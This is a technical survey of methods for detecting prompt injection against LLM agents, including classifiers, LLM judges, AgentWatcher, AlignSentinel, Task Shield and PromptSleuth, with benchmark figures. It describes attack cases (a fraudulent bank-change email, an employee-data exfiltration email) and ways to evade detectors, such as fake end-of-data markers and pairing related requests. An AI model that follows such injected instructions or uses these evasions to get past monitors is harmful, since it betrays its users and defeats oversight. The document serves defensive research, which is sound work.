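# Detecting prompt injection by extracting goals, authority claims and requested actions

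## Prompt injection and what a detector can extract from text

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model will read, and the text leads the model to act for the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly defines it as instructions in external content that aim to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The term dates from 2022. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, report that OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks for language model applications since 2023. They also describe working exploits, including one that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim.

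Many detectors are danger classifiers, which label or score a text as malicious without comparing it with the user's request. Some developers instead use an open-ended judge, a language model that decides in general terms whether a text is an attack. A smaller group of methods extracts the writer's goal, the authority the writer claims and the actions requested, then compares these with what the user wanted.

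### How an agent reads untrusted text

An agent is a language model with access to tools, meaning functions that search a mailbox, open a web page or send a payment. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop. At each step, the model receives the developer's system prompt, the user's task, and the full history of its actions and their results. It then produces reasoning or reply text and a set of tool calls. Software runs the calls and adds the results to the history. The loop ends when the model makes no further calls.

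The developer and the user wrote the first two texts, but anyone may have written the results, which can include emails, shared documents and product reviews. Untrusted text is text that someone other than the user or operator may have written. Because every result stays in the history, a hostile email that the agent opens at step three can influence a payment it makes at step nine.

SQL injection is a related problem that programmers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers now send the form's contents separately from the command, so the database engine cannot interpret those contents as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model receives one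 sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which someone with few privileges tricks a privileged program into using its powers for them.

Vendors train models to give some sources more authority than others. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several vendors' documents, the trainer's hard rules come first, then the platform's and developer's prompts, then the user's message, while tool outputs, web pages and retrieved documents carry no authority. Models learn this ranking in training, but no underlying mechanism enforces it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel said that a successful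 injection once produced a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real actions.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types something that overrides the operator's system prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants text where the agent will find it. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

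A jailbreak instead targets the model's own safety training, to get content that the model learned to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by whether there was an instruction to override. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, because it breaks only the shop's rules. Using a trick question to get forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak. Some attacks are both injections and jailbreaks.

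Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but in indirect injection, as He and colleagues stress, the user's request remains legitimate, and an agent that drops it has failed even if the attacker got nothing. The defender against indirect injection also has a trusted statement of what the user wants, which is missing in direct injection. Extraction methods depend on that statement, so they mostly address indirect injection.

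### Goal, authority claim and requested action

An attacker can rewrite a message endlessly and still want the same thing. Damianakis and Psounis therefore separate an injection's request, the behaviour the attacker wants, from its construction and its delivery. The request is an attractive target for detection because the attacker cannot drop it without abandoning the attack.

Three fields describe a request in enough detail to check it. The goal is the outcome that the text is meant to bring about. An authority claim is a statement in the text that its author has the right to give orders, or that someone has already granted permission. A requested action is a specific step that the author wants the system to take, such as sending a file to an address. An extraction record is a fixed set of such fields, filled in from a text. Most published systems fill in only one or two of these three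 fields.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise this month's invoices. The assistant searches the mailbox and opens an email that appears to come from a supplier. The sender says that the supplier has switched banks and that the finance director has approved the new details, then asks for a change to the payee account before the next payment run.

| Field | Entry from the email | What a detector can check it against |
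|---|---|---|
| Goal | The company's future payments reach a new bank account | The user wants a summary of invoices |
| Authority claim | The finance director has approved the change | The email came from outside the company; no message or record from the director confirms it |
| Requested action | Replace the account number in the payee record | The user task requires reading and summarising, and no change to any record |

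Nothing in the email's wording is dangerous. Suppliers change banks, directors approve such changes, and clerks update payee records every week. The email contains no order to disregard earlier instructions, no concealed text and no mention of an AI system. An honest supplier could send an identical message, and a detector given only the message must then give the honest and fraudulent copies the same score. The two copies differ in the user task and in what the director really decided, neither of which the detector can get from the text. The middle row of the table also relies on provenance, which is the recorded source of a text or value rather than the source stated in the text.

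Real attacks follow this pattern. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that was written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email listed human-resources chores, stated that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles, and asked it to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research across the day's emails. OpenAI says a filter has to detect a lie in such a message, often without the necessary context.

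Searching for known attack phrases also flags harmless text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of about 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 (43%) were confirmed as real injections. Such phrases also appear in harmless text such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

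Filling in the record is harder than listing imperative verbs. Linguists divide a request into its content (what the speaker wants done) and its force (order, plea, suggestion), and a speaker can leave either one implicit. Someone who wants a song translated may write only "Here's the song." In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) labelled 2,000 messages to ChatGPT and found that the share explicitly naming the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. The messages came from ordinary users, not attackers, but a model that acts on hints from its user may well act on hints in an email, so an extractor has to recover implied requests too.

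### A decision rule

The record leads to a simple rule: flag a requested action if the user task does not cover it and no verified source authorises it. The rule serves to organise the published systems and experiments, and is not itself a published result. In the invoice case both conditions hold. The user wanted a summary, and the only evidence of approval is the email that asks for the change. An authority claim therefore never counts as authorisation under the rule; it only identifies a person or record to check. (Forged authority has its own experiments, described later.)

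To judge whether the user's task covers an action, the detector needs the values inside the action and where each one came from. In AgentDojo, a test suite described below, one user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file. The task covers a payment, but the account number comes from the file, so anyone who can edit the file can choose the account. If the detector recorded only "make a payment", the payment would pass inspection even if an attacker had changed the account number.

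Some users also deliberately ask an agent to follow instructions in the data. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, give the example of a request to complete every to-do item in an email, and argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark that email as trusted. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against very broad requests, such as reviewing a mailbox and taking whatever action is needed. The rule would flag almost nothing under such a request, because nearly any action would fall within it.

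Some attacks involve no obvious action. Kang and colleagues mention an attacker who wants misinformation or a phishing link to appear in an email summary. The user asked for a summary and the agent calls no unexpected tool, so the rule catches this attack only if the extractor records "include this link" as a separate requested action.

### Error rates and the base-rate problem

Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly, and researchers measure it with and without an attack. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses all work has an attack success rate of zero but completes no user tasks.

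A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. A missed attack can still fail, because the model may ignore the injected request. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a resistant model, a good detector, or both.

Error rates that look small can produce a useless stream of alarms when attacks are rare. Take 100,000 texts, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. It catches 95 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless texts, which makes 999 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7%. In general, if p is the share of texts that are attacks, r the share of attacks caught and f the false positive rate,

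precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The false positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a tenth of its assumed value, for half of the alarms to be real.

Test results for real detectors roughly match the calculation above. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) computed precision for two classifiers at different ratios of harmless to hostile text. With nine harmless texts per attack, the better classifier reached 89%. At 999 to one, the ratio used above, it fell to 7.0% and the other classifier fell to 3.8%. False alerts can also outnumber true ones when attacks are more common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors that watch an agent's whole run. One of them ranked a random attacked run above a random unattacked run 88% of the time, yet it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs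 were attacks.

The base rate is uncertain and surely differs between settings. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in their crawl of 1.2 billion addresses, roughly one in 124,000. Their keyword search misses injections in unfamiliar wording, so that figure is a lower bound. The inbox of a finance department probably attracts more attacks than an average web page. The number of injections is also changing. Google repeatedly scanned an archive of the public web and reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

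False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task involves many texts. If a detector screens ten harmless tool results per task and independently flags each with 1% probability, it interrupts almost one harmless task in ten. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports the share of attacks each detector catches at a 1% false positive rate, along with the share of clean tasks that contain at least one flagged result. An extraction method that invents a request in one harmless email per hundred produces the same 999 false alarms, unless a later comparison with the user task removes them.

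### Static and adaptive attacks

All of these rates depend on the attacker. A static attack is a text fixed before the defender chooses a defence. An adaptive attacker plants a text, watches how the defended agent behaves, revises the text and tries again. He et al. and Kang et al. both assume that an adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. In He et al., the attacker can otherwise only observe the agent's behaviour, while in Kang et al. the attacker also knows the model's weights.

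Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that static tests are not enough, because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but is still weak. An adaptive attacker might search for wording that keeps an extraction method from recording the requested action, or that makes the action look like part of the user's task.

### AgentDojo and Mind2Web

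Two test suites recur in the experiments. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built, simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs each of 97 user tasks with each attacker goal in the same environment, for 629 attack cases in the original release, and places the injected text where a third party could plausibly have written it. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes for the result the attacker wanted, such as a money transfer or a sent email. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings, so results from different versions of the suite are not exactly comparable. A newer suite, AgentDyn, adds longer tasks and helpful instructions from third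 parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). Those instructions matter for extraction because a detector that rejects every request in untrusted text will block some that the user needs.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tests how competently agents complete web tasks and contains no attacks. It has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with recorded copies of the pages. At each step the agent must choose a page element and whether to click, type or select. *AdvAgent* (2024) built an injection test from 440 of these tasks in which a wrong action could have severe consequences. Kang and colleagues use this version, so their Mind2Web attack success rates come from tasks chosen for their high stakes.

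## Classifiers that ask whether text is dangerous

Developers usually build a danger classifier by fine-tuning a small language model, or training it further, on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. An open-ended judge does the same job with a general model and a written prompt.

### From text to score to verdict

BrowseSafe-Guard is a recent classifier for web pages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, describe how they built it from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced the model's usual output, a prediction of the next token, with a single number. Software cuts a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, and the model scores each one. The page's score is that of its highest-scoring window:

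s(x) = max f(w) over all windows w in page x.

The software reports an injection if s(x) reaches a fixed threshold. Taking the maximum prevents harmless text on a long page from diluting the score of one hostile paragraph, but it also gives longer pages more chances to trigger a false alarm.

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. Chen and colleagues report results as F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged pages that contain attacks) and recall (the share of attacks caught). On pages converted to Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks), their main threshold gave an F1 of 93.3 and flagged 7.4% of clean pages. A stricter threshold flagged 0.9% of clean pages but lowered F1 to 90.6.

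Speed and price are the best arguments for such classifiers. BrowseSafe-Guard takes between 81 and 213 milliseconds per page on one GPU. It costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for frontier models prompted to do the same job. Because the classification does not depend on the user's task, an operator could also compute it once per page and reuse it for every user.

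Most injections on real websites are also crude enough for a classifier to catch. Of the 38,675 that Chen and colleagues collected, 96% contain explicit instructions. The researchers put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replayed 1,024 of these injections unchanged. The filter blocked 94.5% of the injected pages, and the attack success rate fell from 4.0% to 1.4%. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of clean tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. The filter therefore prevented two or three successful attacks per hundred attacked tasks and caused six or seven failures per hundred clean tasks. That tradeoff is worthwhile only where a successful attack does far more harm than a failed task. It is worse against attackers who revise their text, as results discussed later show.

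### What training examples teach a classifier

Training rewards any feature that separates attacks from harmless texts, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the writer's intent. If most attacks in the training set share a few phrases, a model can do well by learning the phrases. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let z be the label of a training text x, and let φ(x) be a surface feature such as a particular word. The danger arises when

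I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z),

because a model can then fit the labels using φ(x) alone.

In a study published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Li and colleagues looked for three such shortcuts in seven defences. They used only harmless test prompts, so every refusal was an error. Five of the defences are danger classifiers that screen a prompt before the main model receives it. The other two, StruQ and SecAlign, are methods for fine-tuning the main model itself to resist injected instructions. The researchers tested these two on small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

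Only the test of trigger words covered all seven defences. It used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override". For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and the same 113 prompts with the trigger words removed.

| Classifier | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts flagged after removing the words |
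|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper claims that a single trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure is based on Lakera Guard's rise of 49.4 percentage points, which comes from comparing prompts that contain three trigger words with a different set of prompts. Removing the trigger words from the same prompts is a cleaner test. By that measure, trigger words account for 30 points of ProtectAI's false-alarm rate, 11 of Lakera Guard's and less than one of Deepset's. Something else about the 113 prompts, perhaps their subject matter, also set off most of the classifiers.

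Li and colleagues also tested Llama and Mistral by asking them whether each prompt was an injection. Without any added defence, Llama flagged 7.1% of the harmless prompts with trigger words and Mistral flagged 2.7%. These rates were much lower than those of most of the classifiers, but a model that answered "no" to every prompt would have had a perfect score.

The test for position bias covered only StruQ and SecAlign. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model gave no usable answer to each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, undefended Mistral gave no usable answer to the second question 2.3% of the time. The rate was 62.2% with StruQ and 89.6% with SecAlign, although both versions almost always answered the first.

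Llama with StruQ had the highest rate, 90.0%, but that result is harder to interpret because the Llama prompt put the second question in a separate field marked as input. StruQ trains a model to give instructions priority over such fields, so leaving the question unanswered was close to the intended behaviour. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same instruction, so its results are better evidence of a bias against later text. In another test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question onwards. This bias would be a problem in an agent, because the latest text is often the tool result it needs.

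Li and colleagues tested unfamiliar topics by measuring accuracy on exam questions far from the security-related material in the defences' training data. They report drops of up to 40%, but the largest fall in their averaged results is 18.8 percentage points, from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama with StruQ. One of the three exams, the AIME mathematics competition, could not contribute to any fall because the undefended models scored zero on it. The study had no matching set of familiar topics, so its results show that fine-tuning lowered accuracy, but not that the unfamiliar topics were the cause.

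Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless training examples that resemble attacks. Chen and colleagues did something related for BrowseSafe-Guard by pairing every attacked page x⁺ with a copy x⁻ that lacks the injection. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, training adds a penalty that grows as

m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)

increases, which pushes the attacked page's score above its copy's by a margin m. The two pages share their topic, layout and ordinary instructions, so the detector cannot use those to tell them apart. It can still learn the stock phrases of injections, because they appear only in the attacked copy.

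### Asking a general model for a verdict

An open-ended judge needs no training set. The prompt describes what an injection is, the software adds the text to be checked, and the model answers yes or no. Chen and colleagues' prompt defines several kinds of injection, gives worked examples, and instructs the model to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent is clear. The model must return a 0 or a 1 with a short explanation.

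PromptArmor, a well-known judge of this kind introduced in 2025, prompts a model to find injected instructions and removes the suspect passages before the agent's own model receives the text. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system. On AgentDojo, PromptArmor reduced attack success from 22% to 14% or 15%, depending on the attack, with no loss of utility. On WASP, a test suite for web agents, success fell from 31% to 8%. It barely helped when injections were in long government reports, where direct attacks succeeded 86% of the time without a defence and 85% with PromptArmor. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, and a prompted judge's performance depends heavily on the model that runs it.

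In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues tested 16 current models as judges on 9,175 pairs of web pages. The dataset contains 38,675 pairs, and 32,187 of the injections come from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Each model received a page as HTML source, Markdown, or an accessibility tree, the outline of a page that browsers supply to screen readers. None of the models received the user's task, although the dataset includes one for every page. Each cell below gives F1, then the false positive rate.

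| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 / 1.4% | 93.3 / 7.4% | 93.0 / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 / 14.3% | 91.3 / 15.1% | 91.6 / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 / 21.0% | 89.0 / 21.2% | 89.7 / 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 / 22.7% | 90.1 / 19.2% | 90.7 / 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 / 4.0% | 84.9 / 3.8% | 84.4 / 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 / 66.9% | 71.8 / 68.7% | 72.6 / 71.1% |

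GPT-6 Astra was the best general model in every text format, but it flagged about one clean page in seven. If one page in a thousand held an attack, as in the earlier example, it would raise roughly 150 false alarms on HTML for each attack it caught. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, and a model that isn't given the user's task has little basis for telling a strange request from a useful one.

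BrowseSafe-Guard beat every general model, but it had the advantage of training on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test. The way Chen and colleagues built that collection probably raises all the detectors' scores. Three frontier models each voted twice on whether a live page contained an injection, and the page was kept only if at least four of the six votes were yes, so the test mostly lacks attacks that such models fail to recognise.

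Page format changed which attacks the models caught. Compared with HTML, Markdown reduced recall by 4 points for attacks that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, and by 14 to 16 points for subtler types, such as text meant to change the agent's role or override its preferences. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 74% of attacks in its best single format and 88% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. Checking several formats also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

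Screenshots were much harder than text for some models. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.4 on its best text format to 37.5 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 83.2 to 78.7. The version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on screenshots reached 93.3.

Chen and colleagues do not break down their detection scores by language, so it is unclear from their study whether judges do worse outside English. Such a breakdown would leave small samples for most other languages, because English appears in 89% of the injections. The injection and the page share no language in 24.4% of pairs, usually because an English injection is on a page in another language.

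A model may also follow an injection that it can recognise. Chen and colleagues ran 15 of the models as agents on the attacked pages and found 11,035 cases in which a model at least partly followed the injection. In 74% of these cases, the same model had flagged the page when asked to judge it in a separate test. An operator who relies on a model to recognise injections therefore needs to run the check as a separate step.

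### Giving the judge explicit rules

Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher changes both the judge's question and its evidence. Once the agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher uses a language model's attention weights, which determine how strongly one token draws on another, to find the passages that most influenced that action. It finds the ten-token stretch of untrusted text with the highest average attention, keeps it with the 150 tokens before and the 50 after, and repeats this until it has three separate passages.

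A second model, the monitor, receives those passages, a summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Ten rules describe injections, such as text that requests work beyond the task or imitates a system message. Further rules for agents list harmless exceptions, such as instructions that the agent must follow to complete the task and content from a source that the user named. The monitor gives a short explanation and a verdict, and copies out any injected instruction it finds. AgentWatcher therefore extracts requested actions in the attacker's own words. It has no separate field for the goal or for authority claims, though one of its rules covers a type of false authority.

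On 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while utility fell from 73% to 71%. On WASP, it reduced attack success from 31% to 2%. The design details seem to matter less than the overall approach. On AgentDojo, results barely changed when Wang and colleagues gave the monitor the whole context instead of selected passages, or used a monitor without special training. Most rule sets written by another model also worked about as well as the hand-written one. The gain over PromptArmor may therefore come as much from giving the monitor the user's task and the proposed action as from the rules.

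Under the exception for named sources, if the user asks for an email from Alice, the monitor should treat instructions in that email as harmless. This protects honest requests but also helps anyone who has taken over her account. On AgentDyn, the test suite with helpful third-party instructions, AgentWatcher made the opposite mistake of flagging harmless instructions. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 48.3% of user tasks. In one case, the user wanted a pencil set, and the monitor flagged a harmless email in which Alice asked for a light bulb and supplied her login details. Halting the agent at such a message also keeps the user from getting the pencil set, whereas declining only the light bulb purchase would have let the user's task continue.

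Each check takes 8.2 seconds on average, so Wang and colleagues recommend running the monitor only before high-risk actions, such as shell commands. This saves time but would miss attacks that don't require a high-risk action, including a phishing link placed in a summary.

Wang and colleagues wrote four kinds of text aimed at the monitor for their adaptive test, including false assurances that the content was safe and fake markers for the end of the untrusted text. They also ran two automated methods that repeatedly rewrote an attack using feedback from both the main model and the monitor. Attack success stayed between 3% and 9%, compared with 21% to 60% without a defence. All of these tests used a code-completion dataset, so they give little evidence of how well AgentWatcher would protect an agent with access to email or payments.

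### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection tests for injected instructions by checking whether a model follows them. The defender tells a separate model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted text. If the model does not repeat the string, the defender assumes that it obeyed an instruction in the text. DataSentinel makes the test more sensitive by fine-tuning the separate model to be especially easy to hijack. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the design has a structural weakness because the check and the untrusted text share one prompt, so an attacker who knows about the check can influence its result.

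Even without such an attacker, the method detects whether a text diverts the model, not whether its instructions conflict with what the user wanted. In the AgentWatcher comparison, DataSentinel reduced utility on WASP from 99% to 42%.

### Separating helpful instructions from conflicting ones

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that confusion by dividing texts into three classes. A misaligned text contains an instruction meant to override the intended task, an aligned text contains an instruction that fits the task, and a non-instruction text contains no instruction. Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant for shoe coupons. A search result that only lists coupons is a non-instruction text. If it also includes a suggestion to try them at checkout, it is aligned. If it includes an instruction for the assistant to help with a resale scam, it is misaligned.

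AlignSentinel does not read the wording directly. It takes the attention weights between the untrusted text x and the trusted instruction s, which is the user's request in indirect injection. For token i of x and token j of s, the weights from every layer and attention head form a vector z with one entry per head. The simpler version of the detector averages these vectors over all token pairs,

z̄ = (1 / (|x|·|s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ,

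where |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens, and passes the result to a small network that picks one of the three classes. Misaligned texts tend to show weaker attention to the user's request. A second version processes each vector before averaging and usually does better. Neither version fills in a goal, an authority claim or a requested action, but both compare the text with the user's task, which an ordinary danger classifier cannot do.

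Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a test set covering 80 simulated agents in eight fields, such as coding and shopping. On tool results, AlignSentinel's false positive and false negative rates were at most 1% in every field. Prompt Guard 2, which had few false alarms in the trigger-word test, missed 70% to 100% of the misaligned texts. DataSentinel's false positive rate ranged from 0% to 48%.

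The third class made little difference. A version of AlignSentinel with only two classes, misaligned and everything else, had error rates of at most 4%. A more serious problem is that the test set is too easy to show how well AlignSentinel would handle a message like the invoice email, where the same words can be honest or fraudulent. An ordinary text classifier, trained on the same examples but given only the tool result, made no errors in four of the eight fields, so the misaligned texts in those fields were recognisable without the user's request. AlignSentinel did transfer well to the tool-use part of another benchmark, IHEval, where it missed at most 3% of conflicting instructions.

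The adaptive test gave the attacker access to the detector's internals. An automated search revised each injected instruction for 50 steps to make the main model give the attacker's answer and to lower the detector's confidence that the text was misaligned. The share of attacks missed rose from 0% to between 5% and 8%. Not counting detection, the attacks' success rate against the main model fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading the detector and controlling the model.

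The published formula casts doubt on that reading. The search minimises a loss that includes −log p, where p is the detector's probability that the text is misaligned. Minimising that term raises p, which makes the attack easier to detect. If the code follows the formula, the search partly worked against the attacker, and the low miss rates are little evidence that the detector would catch a competent attacker.

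## PromptSleuth, which compares requested tasks with the permitted task

AlignSentinel compares untrusted text with the user's request through attention weights, which a person cannot read. PromptSleuth (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) makes a similar comparison using short phrases. Wang, Zhang and Gu argue that an attacker can reword, encode or split up an instruction in endless ways but always aims to get the model to do an unauthorised task. A detector that identifies the task can therefore ignore the wording.

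PromptSleuth's premise is about authorisation, but the method measures whether two tasks are related. Wang, Zhang and Gu link the two by observing that injected tasks are often unrelated to the legitimate one. An attacker could therefore evade detection by requesting something close to what the system already does.

PromptSleuth's threat model is direct injection. The operator's system prompt sets the permitted task, and the attacker is a customer who types into the chat. Using PromptSleuth in an agent would require treating the user's request as the permitted task and checking tool results instead of the customer's message.

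### Task Shield, a forerunner

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, had already proposed asking whether an instruction serves the user's task instead of whether it is harmful. In their system, a language model lists every actionable instruction in each message, including implied and nested ones. It then gives each instruction i a score cᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each user task j. The total is

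Cᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ,

and Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned if the total is zero.

The scores allow for steps that serve a task indirectly. Checking which meeting rooms are free scores highly because booking a room depends on it. Searching recent files for a budget that the user wants to share gets a middling score because the search might fail. The zero cut-off is lenient, since an attacker's task can pass if the model rates it as contributing even slightly to the user's task.

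When Task Shield finds a misaligned instruction in a tool result, it passes on the result with a warning and a reminder of the user's goals instead of halting the agent, so the legitimate task can continue. It also checks whether the agent's tool calls follow from the user's task and blocks those that don't, contrary to He et al.'s objection that no step in Task Shield checks the agent's next action in this way. The check is still open to the weaker objection that it relies on a language model, which could itself be fooled.

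Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest of three static attacks on AgentDojo from 47.7% to 2.1%, with GPT-4o as both agent and shield. It also raised utility under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. Jia, Wu and colleagues ran each task once, used a single family of models, and acknowledge that adaptive attacks could defeat the extraction and scoring.

### From prompts to task labels

PromptSleuth condenses the instructions much further, using a language model to summarise each task in the system prompt and the user prompt in two to five words. The model then compares the requested tasks with the permitted ones and labels each pair as related or unrelated. Finally, it groups the related tasks and treats any task outside the group as a sign of injection.

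In the paper's main example, an operator restricts an assistant to email management. Suppose a message yields three labels: "send email", "delete message" and "send API token" (an API token is a secret key that gives software access to a service). The first two relate to email management but the third doesn't, so PromptSleuth flags the message. Wang, Zhang and Gu expect PromptSleuth to flag the message even if the attacker asks for an "access credential" instead, because the new label would still be unrelated to email management.

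The published prompt has the model do all of this in one response and return a verdict in a fixed format. PromptSleuth then flags the whole input, including any legitimate requests in it. Its extraction record contains only task labels, with no fields for authority claims, recipients or amounts. Some labels name an action ("send email"), while others are closer to a goal ("manage calendar").

The model that writes the labels also reads the attacker's text. PromptSleuth puts that text in a separate field and tells the model to treat it as data. Nothing enforces this separation, although Wang, Zhang and Gu say it prevents an injection from altering the detector's instructions.

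### Two decision rules

The paper contains two versions of the final step, and they can disagree. In the published prompt, the model reports an injection if any pair of a requested task and a permitted task is unrelated. Algorithm 1, which the paper presents as the formal version, puts all the tasks in one graph and reports an injection only if some task is unrelated to every other task. If P is the set of permitted tasks and R the set of requested tasks, the rules are:

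- Prompt: flag if some r in R is unrelated to some p in P.
- Algorithm 1: flag if some t in P ∪ R is unrelated to every other task in P ∪ R.

The table shows how both rules apply to an email assistant, assuming the model labels email tasks as unrelated to calendar tasks and to tasks involving API tokens.

| Permitted tasks | Requested tasks | Prompt | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email management | Reply to email | Pass | Pass |
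| Email management | Reply to email; send API token | Flag | Flag |
| Email management | Reply to email; find API token; send API token | Flag | Pass |
| Email management; calendar management | Reply to email | Flag | Flag |

In the third row, finding the token and sending it are related to each other, so neither is isolated and Algorithm 1 misses the attack. The attacker must also include the harmless request to reply to an email. Without that request, "email management" would be unrelated to everything else, so Algorithm 1 would flag the input.

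Both rules raise a false alarm in the last row. The prompt's rule does so because replying to an email is unrelated to managing a calendar, and Algorithm 1 does so because the calendar task is isolated. A better rule would flag a requested task only if it is unrelated to every permitted task. Task Shield's sum works this way, because an instruction passes if it has at least one positive score.

The prompt instructs the model to give the verdict directly, so the published results probably reflect the prompt's rule. The model might also apply that rule more sensibly than its literal wording requires. But if a detector implements the paper's Algorithm 1, an attacker could evade it by asking for two related things.

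### PromptSleuth-Bench and the main results

Wang, Zhang and Gu built a test set, PromptSleuth-Bench, by extending AgentDojo and the data used to test DataSentinel. Its prompts have three levels of difficulty. Easy prompts use known attack techniques and contain a single task. Medium prompts also contain a single task but add newer techniques, such as emotional appeals and instructions wrapped in structured data. Hard prompts mix old and new techniques and combine several tasks, some legitimate and some injected.

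Existing defences did worse as the difficulty rose. PromptArmor, the judge that looks for injected instructions, missed 3.7% of attacks at the easy level, 12% at the medium level and 35% at the hard level. The main table gives only one pair of error rates for PromptSleuth across the whole benchmark, so it does not show how the hard prompts affected PromptSleuth.

Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

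| Detector | DataSentinel's benchmark | PromptSleuth-Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSleuth, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% / 0% | 14.46% / 0.09% | 2.85% / 5.30% |
| PromptSleuth, GPT-5-mini | 0% / 0% | 0.08% / 0.07% | 2.40% / 3.40% |
| PromptArmor | 0.67% / 3.67% | 9.26% / 8.25% | 3.64% / 11.67% |
| DataSentinel | 0% / 0% | 4.98% / 66.69% | 0.01% / 48.78% |
| SecAlign | 0% / 59.67% | 45.47% / 49.47% | 38.55% / 86.64% |

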